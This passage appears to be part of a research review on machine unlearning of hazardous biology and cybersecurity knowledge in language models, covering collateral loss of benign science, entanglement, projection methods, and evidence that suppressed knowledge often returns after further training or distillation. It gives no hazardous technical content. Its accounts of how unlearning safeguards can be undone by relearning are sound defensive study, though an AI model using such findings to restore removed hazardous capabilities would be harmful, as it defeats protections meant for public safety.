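Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, used open-ended questions instead. For biology, they tested a model to which Li and colleagues had already applied RMU. They extracted five keywords from each of 200 samples in the WMDP-Bio forget set, then had a language model write harmless questions using those keywords. They also tested three methods related to gradient ascent, with a forget set of 50 harmful exchanges on subjects such as drugs and weapons. A separate language model rated every answer from 1 to 10.

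A question counted as a "knowledge hole" only if the original model answered it well, the unlearned model answered it badly and the forget set didn't contain the answer. In the results the researchers highlight, the unlearned models' answers to 75.2% of the keyword-based questions got the lowest rating, 1, which usually meant the answer was incomplete or gibberish. The original model could answer these questions, and the unlearned models had done well on standard benchmarks.

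The researchers then searched for failures on subjects with no obvious connection to the forget set. They trained another language model to write questions, rewarding it when the unlearned model gave a poor answer. As many as 98.7% of the questions found this way got a rating of 1.

The researchers kept only the questions that had produced the worst answers during the search, which almost guaranteed a very high failure rate. The 98.7% therefore shows that such failures exist and that a determined search can find many of them, but not how much unrelated knowledge was lost or how often an ordinary user would come across a failure. The 75.2% is better evidence of how common the damage is near the target because the researchers wrote those questions without reference to how the unlearned model would answer. But it mixes biology with other subjects, and the researchers deliberately used words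 from the forget set in the questions.

Ko and colleagues also tried to repair the holes, either by retraining the model on the questions it had failed or by adding those questions to the retain set and repeating the unlearning. Models that answered the harmless questions better tended to keep more of the harmful content, and new holes appeared elsewhere. This fits Dolgova and Stich's proof that a retain set can restore its own examples but leave similar ones damaged.

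### Harmful and harmless uses of one concept

Distance from the target is a poor guide to danger when the same concept has both good and bad uses. Kale and Harris (2026) tested this in *ConceptGuard* with 2,583 pairs of texts on 68 concepts, including cybersecurity, encryption and chemical synthesis. Each pair contained a harmful answer and a constructive use of the same concept, similar in length and detail.

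They first trained ordinary models on both kinds of text and then used four methods to unlearn the harmful half. A language model scored the answers for harmfulness on the harmful questions and for helpfulness on the benign ones. Subtracting harmfulness from helpfulness gives a measure they call contextual separation. A model that refuses or garbles everything scores about zero, and so does one that helps everybody. These are some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

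| Version of the model | Helpfulness | Harmfulness | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Trained on both halves | 0.59 | 0.65 | −0.06 |
| Then gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Then RMU | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Trained on the benign half only | 0.67 | 0.05 | 0.62 |

Gradient ascent removed nearly all of the harmful behaviour but also most of the helpful behaviour, even with a retain set. RMU removed about two-thirds of the harmful behaviour and kept most of the helpful behaviour. Its separation was the best of the four unlearning methods on this model, but only half that of the model that had never seen the harmful texts. The result was similar on a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct, where separation was 0.26 for RMU and 0.56 for training on the benign half. For both models, training to refuse the harmful questions also achieved better separation than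 any unlearning method.

The model affected which concepts separated well more than the method did. Automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods on the small Qwen model, but among the three worst for all four on Llama. Chemical synthesis, probably the closest of these concepts to weapons research, was among the worst for at least one method on both models. A developer therefore can't assume that a method that separates a concept's two uses in one model will do so in another.

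This test is easier than the biological one in some respects. GPT-3.5 wrote the harmful texts and GPT-5 wrote the benign ones, so an unlearned model might tell them apart by style. Kale and Harris also left out concepts they considered inherently malicious, including bioterrorism, so most of the material concerns fraud, disinformation and similar harms. If unlearning struggles to separate harmful from benign uses here, there is little reason to expect it to do better with virology, where a vaccine researcher and an attacker may need the same facts.

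### How much of the loss is intended

Some of these losses are intentional, since Li and colleagues set out to remove expert virology. A virologist may be worse off if a model no longer knows how to reconstruct viruses, but the developer intended that loss. Rinberg and colleagues leave open how losses should decrease with distance from the target knowledge, but they think equal loss at every distance would probably be bad, because the model would forget too little near the target and too much elsewhere.

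This argument is convincing for the closest topics, but it covers only part of the measured damage. The MMLU questions test introductory virology, and Li and colleagues treat losing that knowledge as a failure. Rhinovirus, a common cause of colds, is at ranks 50 to 100 in the influenza example, and herd immunity is further away. A biosecurity developer has little apparent reason to want a model to know less about either. Viral pneumonia is closer to the target, but a medical student would need to know about it too.

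Ko and colleagues measure damage in a way that favors unlearning. If a document in the forget set explains what COVID-19 is, they treat every question that the explanation could answer as intended forgetting, even if the question is harmless, and don't count it as damage. With RMU's forget set, this rule excludes a good deal of ordinary biology, and the damage they found is in the questions that remained.

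A developer might still accept the loss of introductory virology if it made a biological attack much less likely. That is a judgement about risk, which accuracy scores don't measure. Li and colleagues decided against unlearning hazardous chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities. For biology, they suggested giving approved researchers access to the original model, which would reduce the loss for virologists but not for students or doctors without approval.

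### The models behind these results

All of these experiments used fairly small open models from 2023 and 2024, mostly with 3 to 34 billion weights. None tested the leading models of late 2026, which are several generations newer and far more capable, so the exact percentages shouldn't be applied to those models.

There is some evidence that larger models separate harmful and benign knowledge better. In experiments by Kale and Harris, separation after RMU rose from 0.26 in a Qwen model with 3 billion weights to 0.37 with 7 billion and 0.53 with 32 billion. Separation in the original models also rose with size, from 0.22 to 0.27 and 0.38, so RMU's advantage over them grew less, from 0.04 to 0.10 and 0.15. With another method, SimNPO, separation stopped improving after 7 billion weights.

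The biology results are less encouraging because size alone didn't protect the neighbouring science in these models. Yi-34B lost all of its measurable virology knowledge under RMU, as did the much smaller Zephyr-7B. Under ELM, its losses followed almost the same curve as those of models a fifth of its size. However, a model with 34 billion weights is too small to show whether size would protect this knowledge in a frontier model.

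## Whether unlearned knowledge is gone or only blocked

After unlearning with RMU, Yi-34B did no better than guessing on ordinary virology questions, but that score doesn't show whether the virology is gone from its weights or only blocked. If knowledge is only blocked, the hazardous part may come back, and the benign part may be easy to restore.

### Matching unlearning to the memory experiments

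Training a model against a fact resembles the Think/No-Think task, because both target the item itself. Training on a retain set resembles retrieval practice, because both strengthen some items and leave related ones unpractised. Xu and Strohmer (2025) draw much the same parallel in *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization*, comparing the part of their method that hides the forget set to memory suppression and the part that preserves useful performance to retrieval practice.

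Applying the dispute about inhibition and interference to unlearned models is an analogy, not a published finding. On the interference account, the model would still store the fact but would give a stronger competing answer instead. On the inhibition account, the fact itself would be weaker, and the model would answer poorly however the user phrased the question.

A participant in a memory experiment may also remember a word but refuse to say it. Psychologists have tried to rule this out by paying people for every word they recall. *The effectiveness and adaptiveness of suppressing unwanted thoughts* reports that people still forgot the words they had suppressed.

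### A ratio rule at the output

The last step in a language model, softmax, is itself a ratio rule. The model gives every possible next token a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

P(token) = e^(score of the token) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all tokens

Here e^(score) corresponds to a memory's strength. Suppose only three tokens matter: the right answer with a score of 2, "unknown" with 1 and a wrong answer with 0. Their strengths are about 7.4, 2.7 and 1, so the right answer has a probability of 67%. If training raises the score of "unknown" to 4, its strength becomes 54.6 and the right answer's probability drops to 12%, although the right answer's score is still 2.

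Adding the same amount to every score before softmax changes none of the probabilities, so they show only how strong an answer is relative to the others. Because the probabilities must sum to one, raising one answer's probability leaves less for the rest. Robert and Elizabeth Bjork proposed in 1992 that human memory has a similar limit, with less retrieval capacity left for some memories as others become easier to retrieve. Matuschak (2023) notes in *Loss of retrieval strength may be a function of competition* that they offered no empirical support for this.

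*An Illusion of Unlearning?* (2026) shows that classifiers can appear to forget material when only their final layer changes. In one test, training the whole network on retained data alone left accuracy on the forget set at 48% on average. Training only the final layer on the same data reduced it to 0%, while accuracy on retained material was 93%, compared with 94% originally. The earlier layers had not changed, so they still processed the forgotten material as before.

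Softmax compares possible answers to one question, so competition at the output doesn't explain why unlearning also harms answers to other questions. The failures that Ko and colleagues found also don't seem to fit simple blocking, because a stronger competing answer should make the model give a fluent wrong answer instead of gibberish.

### Asking for the same fact another way

Memory researchers test for blocking with a new cue that is independent of the original one. In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, participants given the original cue recalled 78% of suppressed words and 90% of baseline words, a loss of 12 percentage points. With a new cue, they recalled 46% of suppressed words and 53% of baseline words, a loss of 7 points.

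This is weaker evidence for inhibition than it looks. When given a new cue, participants in the same experiment recalled only 47% of the words they had deliberately kept in mind, which is also below the baseline and can't be due to suppression. The loss also varies between people. In the second experiment in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Stronger*, people with more past trauma recalled 59% of baseline words and 50% of heavily suppressed ones from new cues, while people with less trauma recalled 51% of both.

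The equivalent for a language model is to reword the question. If the model then answers correctly and couldn't have guessed or worked out the answer, it must still hold the knowledge. Unlearned models score better on RippleBench than on WMDP-Bio, which may be an example, although the two sets of questions differ in more than wording. Wrong answers to every version are weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, because all the versions may depend on the same damaged step.

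A reworded question is also a poor independent cue, because two questions about a virus will usually both name the virus. If a method has taught the model to scramble its internal activity whenever that name appears, as Dang and colleagues found with forget-set tokens, the model will fail to answer both questions for the same reason.

*Memory Retrieval in Transformers* (2026) argues that language models depend on cues to recall information, much as people do. It reports that distinctive words in a passage act as an index to the model's memory of it, and that certain units respond selectively to those words. The paper proposes unlearning by switching off those units, but acknowledges that its choice of units and keywords is largely arbitrary. If the account is right, switching them off would remove the index entry but might leave the memory itself in place.

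*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) starts from ACT-R, a theory in which recall depends on activation spreading between connected concepts. The paper predicts that if unlearning suppresses an answer but leaves its connections intact, prompts that activate densely connected knowledge will be the most likely to recover it. The interference account does not predict this, because it treats related items as competing with each other rather than helping recall.

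### Storage strength, retrieval strength and relearning

Bjork and Bjork's 1992 theory gives each memory two strengths. Retrieval strength is how easily a person can reach the memory with the cues they have at the moment. Storage strength is how firmly the memory is connected to everything else the person knows. Someone's school French, for example, may have high storage strength and almost no retrieval strength. *Forgetting as a Friend of Learning* (Bjork, 2014) explains that retrieval strength alone determines whether someone can recall an item. Storage strength can only be inferred from how slowly people lose access to a memory and how quickly they regain it.

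Sha, Nunes and Haller (2024), in *"Forgetting" in Machine Learning and Beyond*, bring this distinction into their survey of forgetting in machines. It suggests a way to examine an unlearned model: teach it the material again and see how long that takes. Psychologists call the time a learner gains from earlier learning savings:

savings = (steps to learn from nothing − steps to relearn) ÷ steps to learn from nothing

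If an unlearned model relearns the material in 20 training steps and a model that never saw it needs 100, the savings are 80%. The two models have to be comparable in ability, since an able model learns anything in the area quickly, even if it is new to it.

Storm, Bjork and Bjork (2008), in *Accelerated relearning after retrieval-induced forgetting*, tested the theory's odd prediction that people gain more from restudying a word when its retrieval strength is low. They had 240 students study 48 words in categories and then recall other members of half the categories. Without restudy, students remembered 31% of the words from the practised categories and 36% from the rest. Groups who had just restudied the words for one second each remembered 45% and 42%, so the words that had been harder to recall gained 14 points and the others gained 6.

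This fits the idea that practice had made the words harder to retrieve without erasing them from memory. However, the forgotten words' lead over the others wasn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Later studies disagreed about whether restudy removes the forgetting at all. *Relearning can eliminate the effect of retrieval-induced forgetting* (Storm and Soares, 2022) concludes that it can.

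Relearning part of what was forgotten can also restore the rest. *Distributed Representations Accelerate Evolution of Adaptive Behaviours* describes an experiment in which people learned an unfamiliar keyboard layout, forgot some of it and then relearned part of it. Their memory for the keys they hadn't relearned improved too. The same happens in simple neural networks, where every association is spread over all the weights. Relearning a few associations moves the weights back towards their old values, which improves recall of the others.

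Whether this happens depends on how the network forgot. Stone and Jupp (2008), in *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, proved that in linear networks recovery occurs if the weights drifted at random. If they shrank towards zero, relearning some associations makes the others worse. Two associations are enough to see why. Suppose their inputs have length 1 and an overlap of c, and their correct outputs are unrelated. Relearning the first multiplies the expected squared error on the second by

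1 − c² after random drift

1 + c² after shrinkage

When two associations have an overlap of 0.6, correcting the first after random drift reduces the error on the second by 36%, because it also removes the part of the drift that the two share. After shrinkage, the same correction increases the error on the second by 36%, because it pushes the weights towards an output unrelated to the second association.

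### Dormant knowledge

In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) found that image classifiers could recover unlearned knowledge. They made networks unlearn 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. They chose unusual pictures because a network recognises a typical aeroplane whether or not it trained on that picture. Several methods lowered accuracy on the unusual pictures to around 50%, close to that of a network retrained without them, so the unlearning appeared to have worked.

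The researchers then trained the networks further on retained pictures only. Accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100% for several unlearning methods, including one that, like RMU, alters internal representations. The retrained network stayed near 50%. Since the extra training included no forgotten pictures, what the networks had learned from them must have remained in the weights, as an influence that Siddiqui and colleagues call dormant.

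Further training on benign material is the obvious way to repair collateral loss, but here it also restored what the network was supposed to have lost. Ko and colleagues found a similar conflict in language models when they tried to fill knowledge holes.

Methods that moved the weights further from their original values generally resisted recovery better, but the most resistant also had the lowest accuracy on new pictures. Two of the more resistant older methods push weights towards zero, as Stone and Jupp's theorem would suggest, although their proof covers only linear networks. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that for language models it matters which weights change as well as how much they change. A large change can affect weights that the retained knowledge needs, while a smaller one can resist recovery if it mainly affects weights that matter for the forget set.

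Siddiqui and colleagues chose pictures because dormant knowledge is harder to demonstrate in a language model. Nobody can draw a clean line between permitted and forbidden biology, results depend on how a prompt is phrased, and a model may infer a fact it never stored.

Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger avoided the last problem by using facts that can't be inferred from each other, such as randomly generated birthdays. They trained unlearned models on some of the facts and tested them on the rest. A model that recovered the held-out facts must have kept them. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a post about the experiment, reports that on all four datasets, including a filtered version of WMDP, no method came close to halving accuracy on the held-out facts after this training. The post describes current methods as "much closer to refusal training than to information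 removal".

A commenter objected that a model might relearn quickly even after perfect removal. If everything about Harry Potter were deleted, the model's remaining knowledge could still show what was missing, and a little new material might let it infer the rest. The reply was that a gap so easy to fill offers little protection. That answers the security worry, but the objection still matters for interpreting the results. In a connected subject such as virology, quick relearning could reflect what the model can infer from the biology it still knows, but such inference can't explain the recovery of random birthdays.

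Recovery isn't universal either. *UNO* (2025) made image generators unlearn one class of picture, then compared their relearning with that of a retrained model. The unlearned models regained less than the retrained one when the pictures were handwritten digits, but every unlearned model regained more when they were faces. These were single runs, but they are a reason to make this comparison separately for each kind of material.

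### Identical answers, different weights

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) separated a model's behavior from the knowledge it stores. They trained one small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second on only the English. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on both languages until the two models' outputs barely differed.

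Judging by its answers, the bilingual model had now fully unlearned Korean. But when the researchers taught Korean to both models, it learned much faster than the English-only model, which had never seen any. A third model, which started with random weights and learned to copy the English-only model, picked up Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. The researchers found the same pattern when they removed multiplication and division from a model that could also add and subtract.

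In Bjork's terms, the copying reduced the bilingual model's retrieval strength for Korean to that of a model that never knew the language, but left much of its storage strength. This is a problem for the definition of true forgetting in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, which requires a model to behave like one trained without the forget set. The bilingual model met that requirement on the researchers' tests, so the definition works only if "behave" includes how the model responds to further training.

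Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Lee and colleagues found that distillation can turn suppression into something much closer to deletion. They used ordinary unlearning methods to suppress a model's ability in Korean or multiplication, then trained a student with random initial weights to copy that model. The student learned the missing skill far more slowly than its teacher relearned it, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never had it. The student had started without the dormant knowledge, and the teacher's outputs passed on little of it.

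For hazardous knowledge, Lee and colleagues tried a version that needed less compute on Gemma-2-2B, with a partly damaged copy of the unlearned model as the student. It slowed the relearning of WMDP material in every configuration they tested. It also lowered MMLU by 4.88% on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. MMLU averages scores across many subjects, so this drop is almost no guide to the effect on virology. Lee and colleagues suspect, plausibly, that they trained the student too little, since it saw only 0.015% as much text as the original model.

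Distillation probably also makes collateral loss more permanent. A student model learns from its teacher's outputs, so if the teacher has stopped answering immunology questions, the student won't learn immunology from it, even if the teacher's own knowledge was only blocked. A developer would therefore want to restore the teacher's knowledge of related science before distilling, but the aeroplane experiment suggests that this may also restore the hazardous knowledge.

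### Whether Think/No-Think supports an unlearning principle

Xu and Strohmer judge unlearning by what an observer can infer from a model's output. The observer guesses whether an input came from the retained data alone or from a mixture that includes the forget set. If the observer starts with even odds, the output may shift them by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a chosen tolerance. At ε = 0.1, the observer can be at most 52.5% sure of either answer.

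They describe their method as "blur + reinforce" and write that Think/No-Think and related research provides "intuitive and empirical support" for it. It is fair to call the support intuitive, but hard to defend calling it empirical, because people in these experiments fall far short of the standard. Liu and colleagues' participants still recalled 78% of the words they had suppressed, so an observer could easily tell them from people who had never studied the pairs, who would have recalled almost none.

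In people, practicing recall of some facts can make related, unpracticed facts harder to remember, an effect called retrieval-induced forgetting. If language models behave similarly, reinforcing the knowledge in the retain set could damage related knowledge left out of it.

None of this makes the principle wrong, because their proofs don't rely on the psychology. Its main limitation for biosecurity is that it certifies only outputs. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model shows that a model can give the right outputs and still relearn easily. An output standard may be enough for a model that users can reach only through a company's servers, but is much less reassuring once anyone can download the weights and train them further.

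### Where the comparison breaks down

People who suppress a memory seem to use one part of the brain to restrain another. *Dynamic targeting enables domain-general inhibitory control over action and thought* attributes this to the prefrontal cortex, which it finds can stop both actions and thoughts. An unlearned model has no separate controller that keeps suppressing the knowledge after training has changed the weights. "Inhibition" in a model can therefore only mean that its weights now produce a weaker answer.

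Models also seem to lack people's ability to keep outdated information from interfering with recall. *Unable to Forget* (2025) gave language models a series of updates to the same items and asked for the latest values. Accuracy fell steadily as outdated values accumulated. People resist such interference better, apparently because they discard old information as new information arrives. The experiment tested recall of text in the prompt, not knowledge stored in the weights, so it is only indirect evidence about unlearning.

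Bjork and Bjork assume that storage strength in human memory, once gained, never disappears. In a neural network, a developer can overwrite the weights or replace them with random numbers, so complete deletion is possible. But it is difficult to do this without also deleting the science stored in the same weights.

The comparison with human forgetting is most misleading about connections between facts. These connections can protect people from retrieval-induced forgetting, but in a model they may cause weight changes aimed at one fact to affect others. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* starts from the premise that densely connected knowledge is harder to remove cleanly. If so, the connections that help a student remember virology would also make it harder for a developer to remove virology without affecting related knowledge.

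## Shared internal structure as a cause, and updates designed to spare it

If connections between facts spread the damage, a model that keeps biology more separate from other subjects should lose less of those subjects when a developer removes biology. Interpretability researchers have long suspected this, and they call shared internal structure between two bodies of knowledge entanglement. Earlier studies compared different forget sets or unlearning methods, so the data or the method could have caused the differences they found. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) kept the forget set and the method the same and changed the model.

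### Six models with different degrees of separation

The researchers trained six language models on English Wikipedia, about 3.7 billion tokens. Each model has 254 million weights, which is very small by current standards. The researchers divided the articles into three groups. Biology, about 3.7% of the text, was the forget set. Medicine, chemistry and earth science were the adjacent subjects, and everything else was the retain set.

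Wybitul and colleagues trained one model in the ordinary way. They trained the other five with a special procedure for the last 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of training, or for all of it. Like Anthropic's, this procedure collects what a model learns from biology articles in a small, removable part of the network. They left that part in place because they wanted only the procedure's side effect of making biology more separate from other subjects in the model's representations.

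To check the separation, the researchers averaged the final-layer representations of each test passage into a single point and measured how far apart the subjects' groups of points lay. By all three measures they used, biology moved away from the other subjects as the special procedure took up more of the training. Most of the change came as the procedure's share of training rose from 40% to 60%, which divided the six models into three with less separation and three with more.

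Each model then went through three unlearning methods, WGA, WDR and RMU. WGA is gradient difference with extra weight on the tokens the model predicts most confidently. WDR trains on the retain set while pushing the model's weights away from their original values. None of the methods trained on the adjacent subjects.

The researchers compared the models at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which means that the probability of the right token had fallen by about a third on average (e^−0.4 ≈ 0.67). This table shows how much more the ordinary model lost than the most separated ones:

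| Method | Retain set | Adjacent subjects |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | about 4 times as much | about 4 times as much |
| WDR | about 1.3 times as much | more, but within the margin of error |
| RMU | about 4 times as much | no clear order |

The WDR difference on the retain set was also within the margin of error. Under RMU, the model with 20% special training did about as well as the well-separated ones. The retained losses were about a hundredth the size of those under WDR, so a fourfold reduction was small in absolute terms. RMU damaged the adjacent subjects so little that Wybitul and colleagues think the experiment couldn't have detected an order among the models.

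Results on adjacent subjects are the better guide for biosecurity, because a developer can't put all of medicine in the retain set. Under WGA, separation reduced the damage to these subjects fourfold, which is good evidence that it protects them even when the unlearning method has no safeguard for them.

### Other differences between the models

Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't change entanglement alone, because they changed how the models trained, which may have altered other properties too. The most obvious of these is where the knowledge is stored. A procedure that steers biology into a small part of the network probably leaves it in fewer weights as well as in more distinct representations. Gradient ascent might then do less damage simply because it can reach its target by changing fewer weights.

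The models also had different losses before unlearning, so with the same rise of 0.4, one model may have lost a larger share of its knowledge than another. Each level of special training had only one model, so random variation in training could explain an exception such as the 20% model under RMU.

The result is still hard to explain without entanglement, or something correlated with it, because the effect went in the same direction for three quite different methods. It is less clear how far the result applies to virology. The researchers separated all of biology from other subjects, whereas a biosecurity developer has to separate hazardous virology from closely related immunology, which may be much harder than separating biology from geography.

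### Confining an update to directions that benign text does not use

A developer can't easily reduce entanglement in a finished model, but can try to keep the unlearning update from changing the shared structure. Several recent methods do this with a linear algebra technique called null-space projection.

A layer of the network takes in a list of numbers, h, and multiplies it by a grid of weights, W. If unlearning adds ΔW to the weights, the output becomes

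(W + ΔW)h = Wh + ΔWh

When the product of the weight update ΔW and the layer's input h is zero for a benign passage, the layer responds to that passage exactly as before. To achieve this, the developer runs benign text through the model and finds the directions most prominent in the layer's inputs. The method then removes those directions from every input before multiplying it by ΔW.

Suppose the layer has three dimensions and benign text uses only the first. Stripping out that dimension turns a benign input of (1, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 0), so the update has no effect on it. A hazardous input of (0.8, 0.6, 0) becomes (0, 0.6, 0). The update can act only on this remainder, which has 36% of the original input's squared length.

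If the hazardous input were also (1, 0, 0), nothing would remain. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states this limit generally: no permitted update can change the activity on the forget set if all of it lies in protected directions. This condition is stricter than the one in the gradient theorems, which allow a harmful change to benign text as long as a helpful one cancels it out.

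Benign text usually uses every direction at least slightly. Researchers therefore pick a threshold and treat directions used less than that as free, which makes the protection approximate.

### Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, 2026) applies the idea to knowledge with both good and bad uses. Earlier projection methods mostly protected general web text, while Ronchetti's protects benign questions that closely match hazardous ones, taken from the paired benchmark of Kale and Harris. Ronchetti tested four open models with 3 to 4 billion weights and measured removal on WMDP-Cyber, the cybersecurity part of WMDP, but didn't test the removal of hazardous biology.

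In the last quarter of each model, Ronchetti edited the attention output layers, which pass on information gathered from earlier tokens. With 100 benign questions, 95% of the benign activity in these layers fell within 8.0% of the dimensions on average. The other 92% are largely free of benign activity, but they are useful for unlearning only if hazardous text uses them, and a count of dimensions doesn't measure that.

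The protection is also weaker than 95% suggests. "Activity" here means squared length, so when 5% is unprotected, the unprotected part of a typical benign input is about 22% as long as the whole input (√0.05 ≈ 0.22). A large enough update can act on that part and still substantially change how the model processes the input.

One version of the method uses gradient ascent with the stripped inputs. Another skips training and subtracts the main hazardous directions from the weights in a single step, except for the parts they share with benign text. This edit lowered WMDP-Cyber from 41.1% to 39.1% on Gemma-3-4B and from 38.4% to 31.5% on Granite-4.2-3B. After subtracting the score expected from guessing, Gemma lost about 13% of its measured knowledge and Granite lost about half.

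Granite paid heavily for this. The table gives its scores after the one-step edit at three levels of protection:

| Benign activity protected | WMDP-Cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 38.4% | 52.4% |
| 99% | 36.0% | 47.9% |
| 95% | 31.5% | 41.1% |
| 90% | 28.7% | 35.0% |

At every level, Granite lost more points on general knowledge than on hazardous knowledge. Ronchetti acknowledges that whenever hazardous accuracy fell substantially, general accuracy fell too.

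The paper nevertheless reports at least 99.6% accuracy on the matched benign questions at the 95% level. That figure is the share of questions the model answers instead of refusing, whether or not the answers are right. Granite's score stayed at 99.6% while its MMLU score fell by 11 points, so this measure is nearly useless for detecting lost scientific knowledge.

The gradient version mostly changed how often these models refused. Qwen3.5-4B's compliance with the hazardous requests fell from 22.5% to 3.9%, but its WMDP-Cyber score fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. SmolLM3-3B almost never refused before or after the update. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers a model towards refusing and doesn't erase the facts.

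### Collapsing what facts have in common

A different approach starts from the hazardous text and tries to identify which parts of the update are specific to it. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, use a harmless fact to illustrate the problem. A model can make "Paris" a less likely ending for "The capital of France is" by forgetting the fact, but also by losing the meaning of "capital" or the pattern that a name should follow "is".

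Ordinary unlearning of one fact can also weaken related facts. Researchers estimated that, in a model with about a billion weights, unlearning the capital of France also unlearned the capital of Spain 84% as strongly. They based the estimate on how closely the weight updates for the two facts pointed in the same direction. For distant facts, such as what salt contains, the figure was about 10%.

A weight update is the product of a layer's activations (its inputs) and the gradients at its output. Before multiplying them, CIR removes the average and the most common directions across the training texts from each. It removes the top 24 directions from the activations and the top 36 from the gradients. The reasoning is that whatever many texts share is unlikely to be the particular fact the developer wants to remove.

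CIR works on whole directions because the individual weights involved in side effects differ from one fact to the next. When the researchers used Italy's capital to filter the Paris update, removing whole rows and columns of the weight grid cut the damage to the model's knowledge of Spain's capital from 33% of the intended effect to 5%.

They then tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B with 112 WMDP-Bio questions, stopping once the loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, had risen by 0.1%. Next they ran the same kind of relearning test as Deeb and Roger, training the model on other facts from the same field. The lasting drop in accuracy was 80 times as large as with the best older method, even though the older methods were allowed to raise the WikiText loss by 3%. The ratio is so large partly because the older methods had almost no lasting effect. CIR also benefited from a retain set of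 ordinary biology text, and without one the model still scored 51% after the relearning test.

In 50 unlearning runs, Sondej and Yang found that forgetting generally survived relearning if it occurred before the loss on retained text had risen by 0.1%, but was usually reversible if it occurred later. Their explanation is that damage to common directions is easy to repair because any text on the subject uses them. If so, a method that harms neighbouring science may also fail to remove hazardous knowledge permanently.

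Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, looked for these common directions inside the models. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the 50 directions that varied most on hazardous biology text also accounted for 36.4% of the variation on benign text. When the researchers translated these directions into vocabulary, they got words such as "virus", "RNA" and "the". The less prominent directions were more specific to the hazardous material. In the part of each update that the researchers analysed, the top 50 directions accounted for 33% to 41% with older methods and about 6% with RepSelect.

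RepSelect weakens common directions instead of deleting them. The version that the researchers now recommend divides the update along each direction by how much benign text varies along it. A small example shows why this helps. Suppose the forget set calls for a change of 4 along a common direction and 1 along a rare one, and benign text has a variance of 100 along the common direction and 1 along the rare one. For an update (x, y),

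forgetting = 4x + y

disturbance to benign text = 100x² + y²

If the total disturbance can be at most 1, an update in the original proportions of 4 to 1 achieves forgetting of 0.42. Dividing by the variances changes the proportions to 0.04 to 1 and raises forgetting to 1.08. This discards almost all of the strong signal but produces more than twice as much forgetting for the same disturbance.

This version measures the common directions on the retain set. Sondej and Yang found in 2025 that the forget set worked best, so the advice reversed within a year. Using the retain set makes more sense if the aim is to protect benign text, but the protection then depends more on which benign text the developer chooses.

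### Whether sparing the neighbours leaves more of the hazard

Protecting related knowledge makes removal less complete than it could be if damage didn't matter, because it rules out changes that would have helped to remove the target. Wang and colleagues' results for Zephyr-7B show this trade-off. Gradient ascent reduced scores to about the level of guessing on both WMDP-Bio (24.7%) and MMLU (24.3%). Their own projection method, UUE, reduced WMDP-Bio from 64.5% to 37.0% and left MMLU at 48.7%.

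A method can remove knowledge by ruining the whole model, so it is fairer to compare methods by how much they remove for a given amount of damage. Sondej and colleagues found that, under the same limit on damage, RepSelect removed more knowledge than any of five older methods on each of three models and five datasets. After relearning, the remaining drop was 4 to 40 times that of the best older method.

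That is stronger evidence for selective updates than Ronchetti's, but it may overstate how selective they are. In one test of whether the knowledge would return, the unlearned Llama answered 0.1% of WMDP-Bio questions correctly, compared with 51.7% for the original. That is far below chance, so the update seems to have disrupted the model's ability to handle these questions at all, which could also affect its answers to harmless questions about the same biology.

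Wang and colleagues also report that UUE beat RMU, but their version of RMU was unusually weak. On Yi-34B, it left WMDP-Bio at 51.2% and MMLU at 70.6%. Li and colleagues had reached the same MMLU score with RMU in 2024 while reducing WMDP-Bio to 30.7%. UUE scored 45.2% on WMDP-Bio and 71.0% on MMLU, so it was 0.4 points higher than the original RMU on general knowledge and 14.5 points higher on hazardous knowledge.

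A little protection can leave forgetting almost as strong. When Wang and colleagues made a small model forget invented authors, loosening the threshold tenfold harmed retained knowledge and produced no useful extra forgetting, while tightening it tenfold made forgetting slightly weaker. *KUDA* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relaxes the projection so that it doesn't block too much of the unlearning update, and reports near-complete removal on WMDP with a 1.7% loss of general utility. That is the most encouraging figure for projection, but it is an overall score and doesn't show the effect on virology specifically.

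Precision has another drawback, which these scores don't capture. Sondej and Yang unlearned a list of specific facts and tested some of them. The more narrowly an update targets each fact, the less reason there is to expect it to remove unlisted hazardous facts. Even the same fact in another language may survive. In their example, the ordinary update for France's capital in English matched the German version by 54%, the Russian by 16% and the Portuguese by 4%.

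They estimate that covering hazardous biology in full would require orders of magnitude more facts. Experts would have to write these facts down, and publishing them would be a security risk. Existing collections, such as RMU's forget set, consist mostly of benign text, so they don't suit a precise method.

How much hazardous knowledge must stay in the model to protect related science probably depends on the kind of knowledge. An isolated fact may lie mostly in directions that other knowledge doesn't use, so a developer could remove nearly all of it. A technique that vaccine researchers also use may lie mostly in shared directions, so protecting the model's knowledge of vaccine research would mean leaving much of the technique in place.

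### Whether protection reaches benign text the developer did not supply

Null-space projection protects the directions used by its benign examples, so a new immunology passage benefits to the extent that it uses the same directions. The RepSelect analysis found that the most heavily used directions tend to carry common words and general vocabulary, and these are the ones that a few hundred examples will reveal. A specific fact about antibodies may depend on a rarely used direction, which the method treats as free to change.

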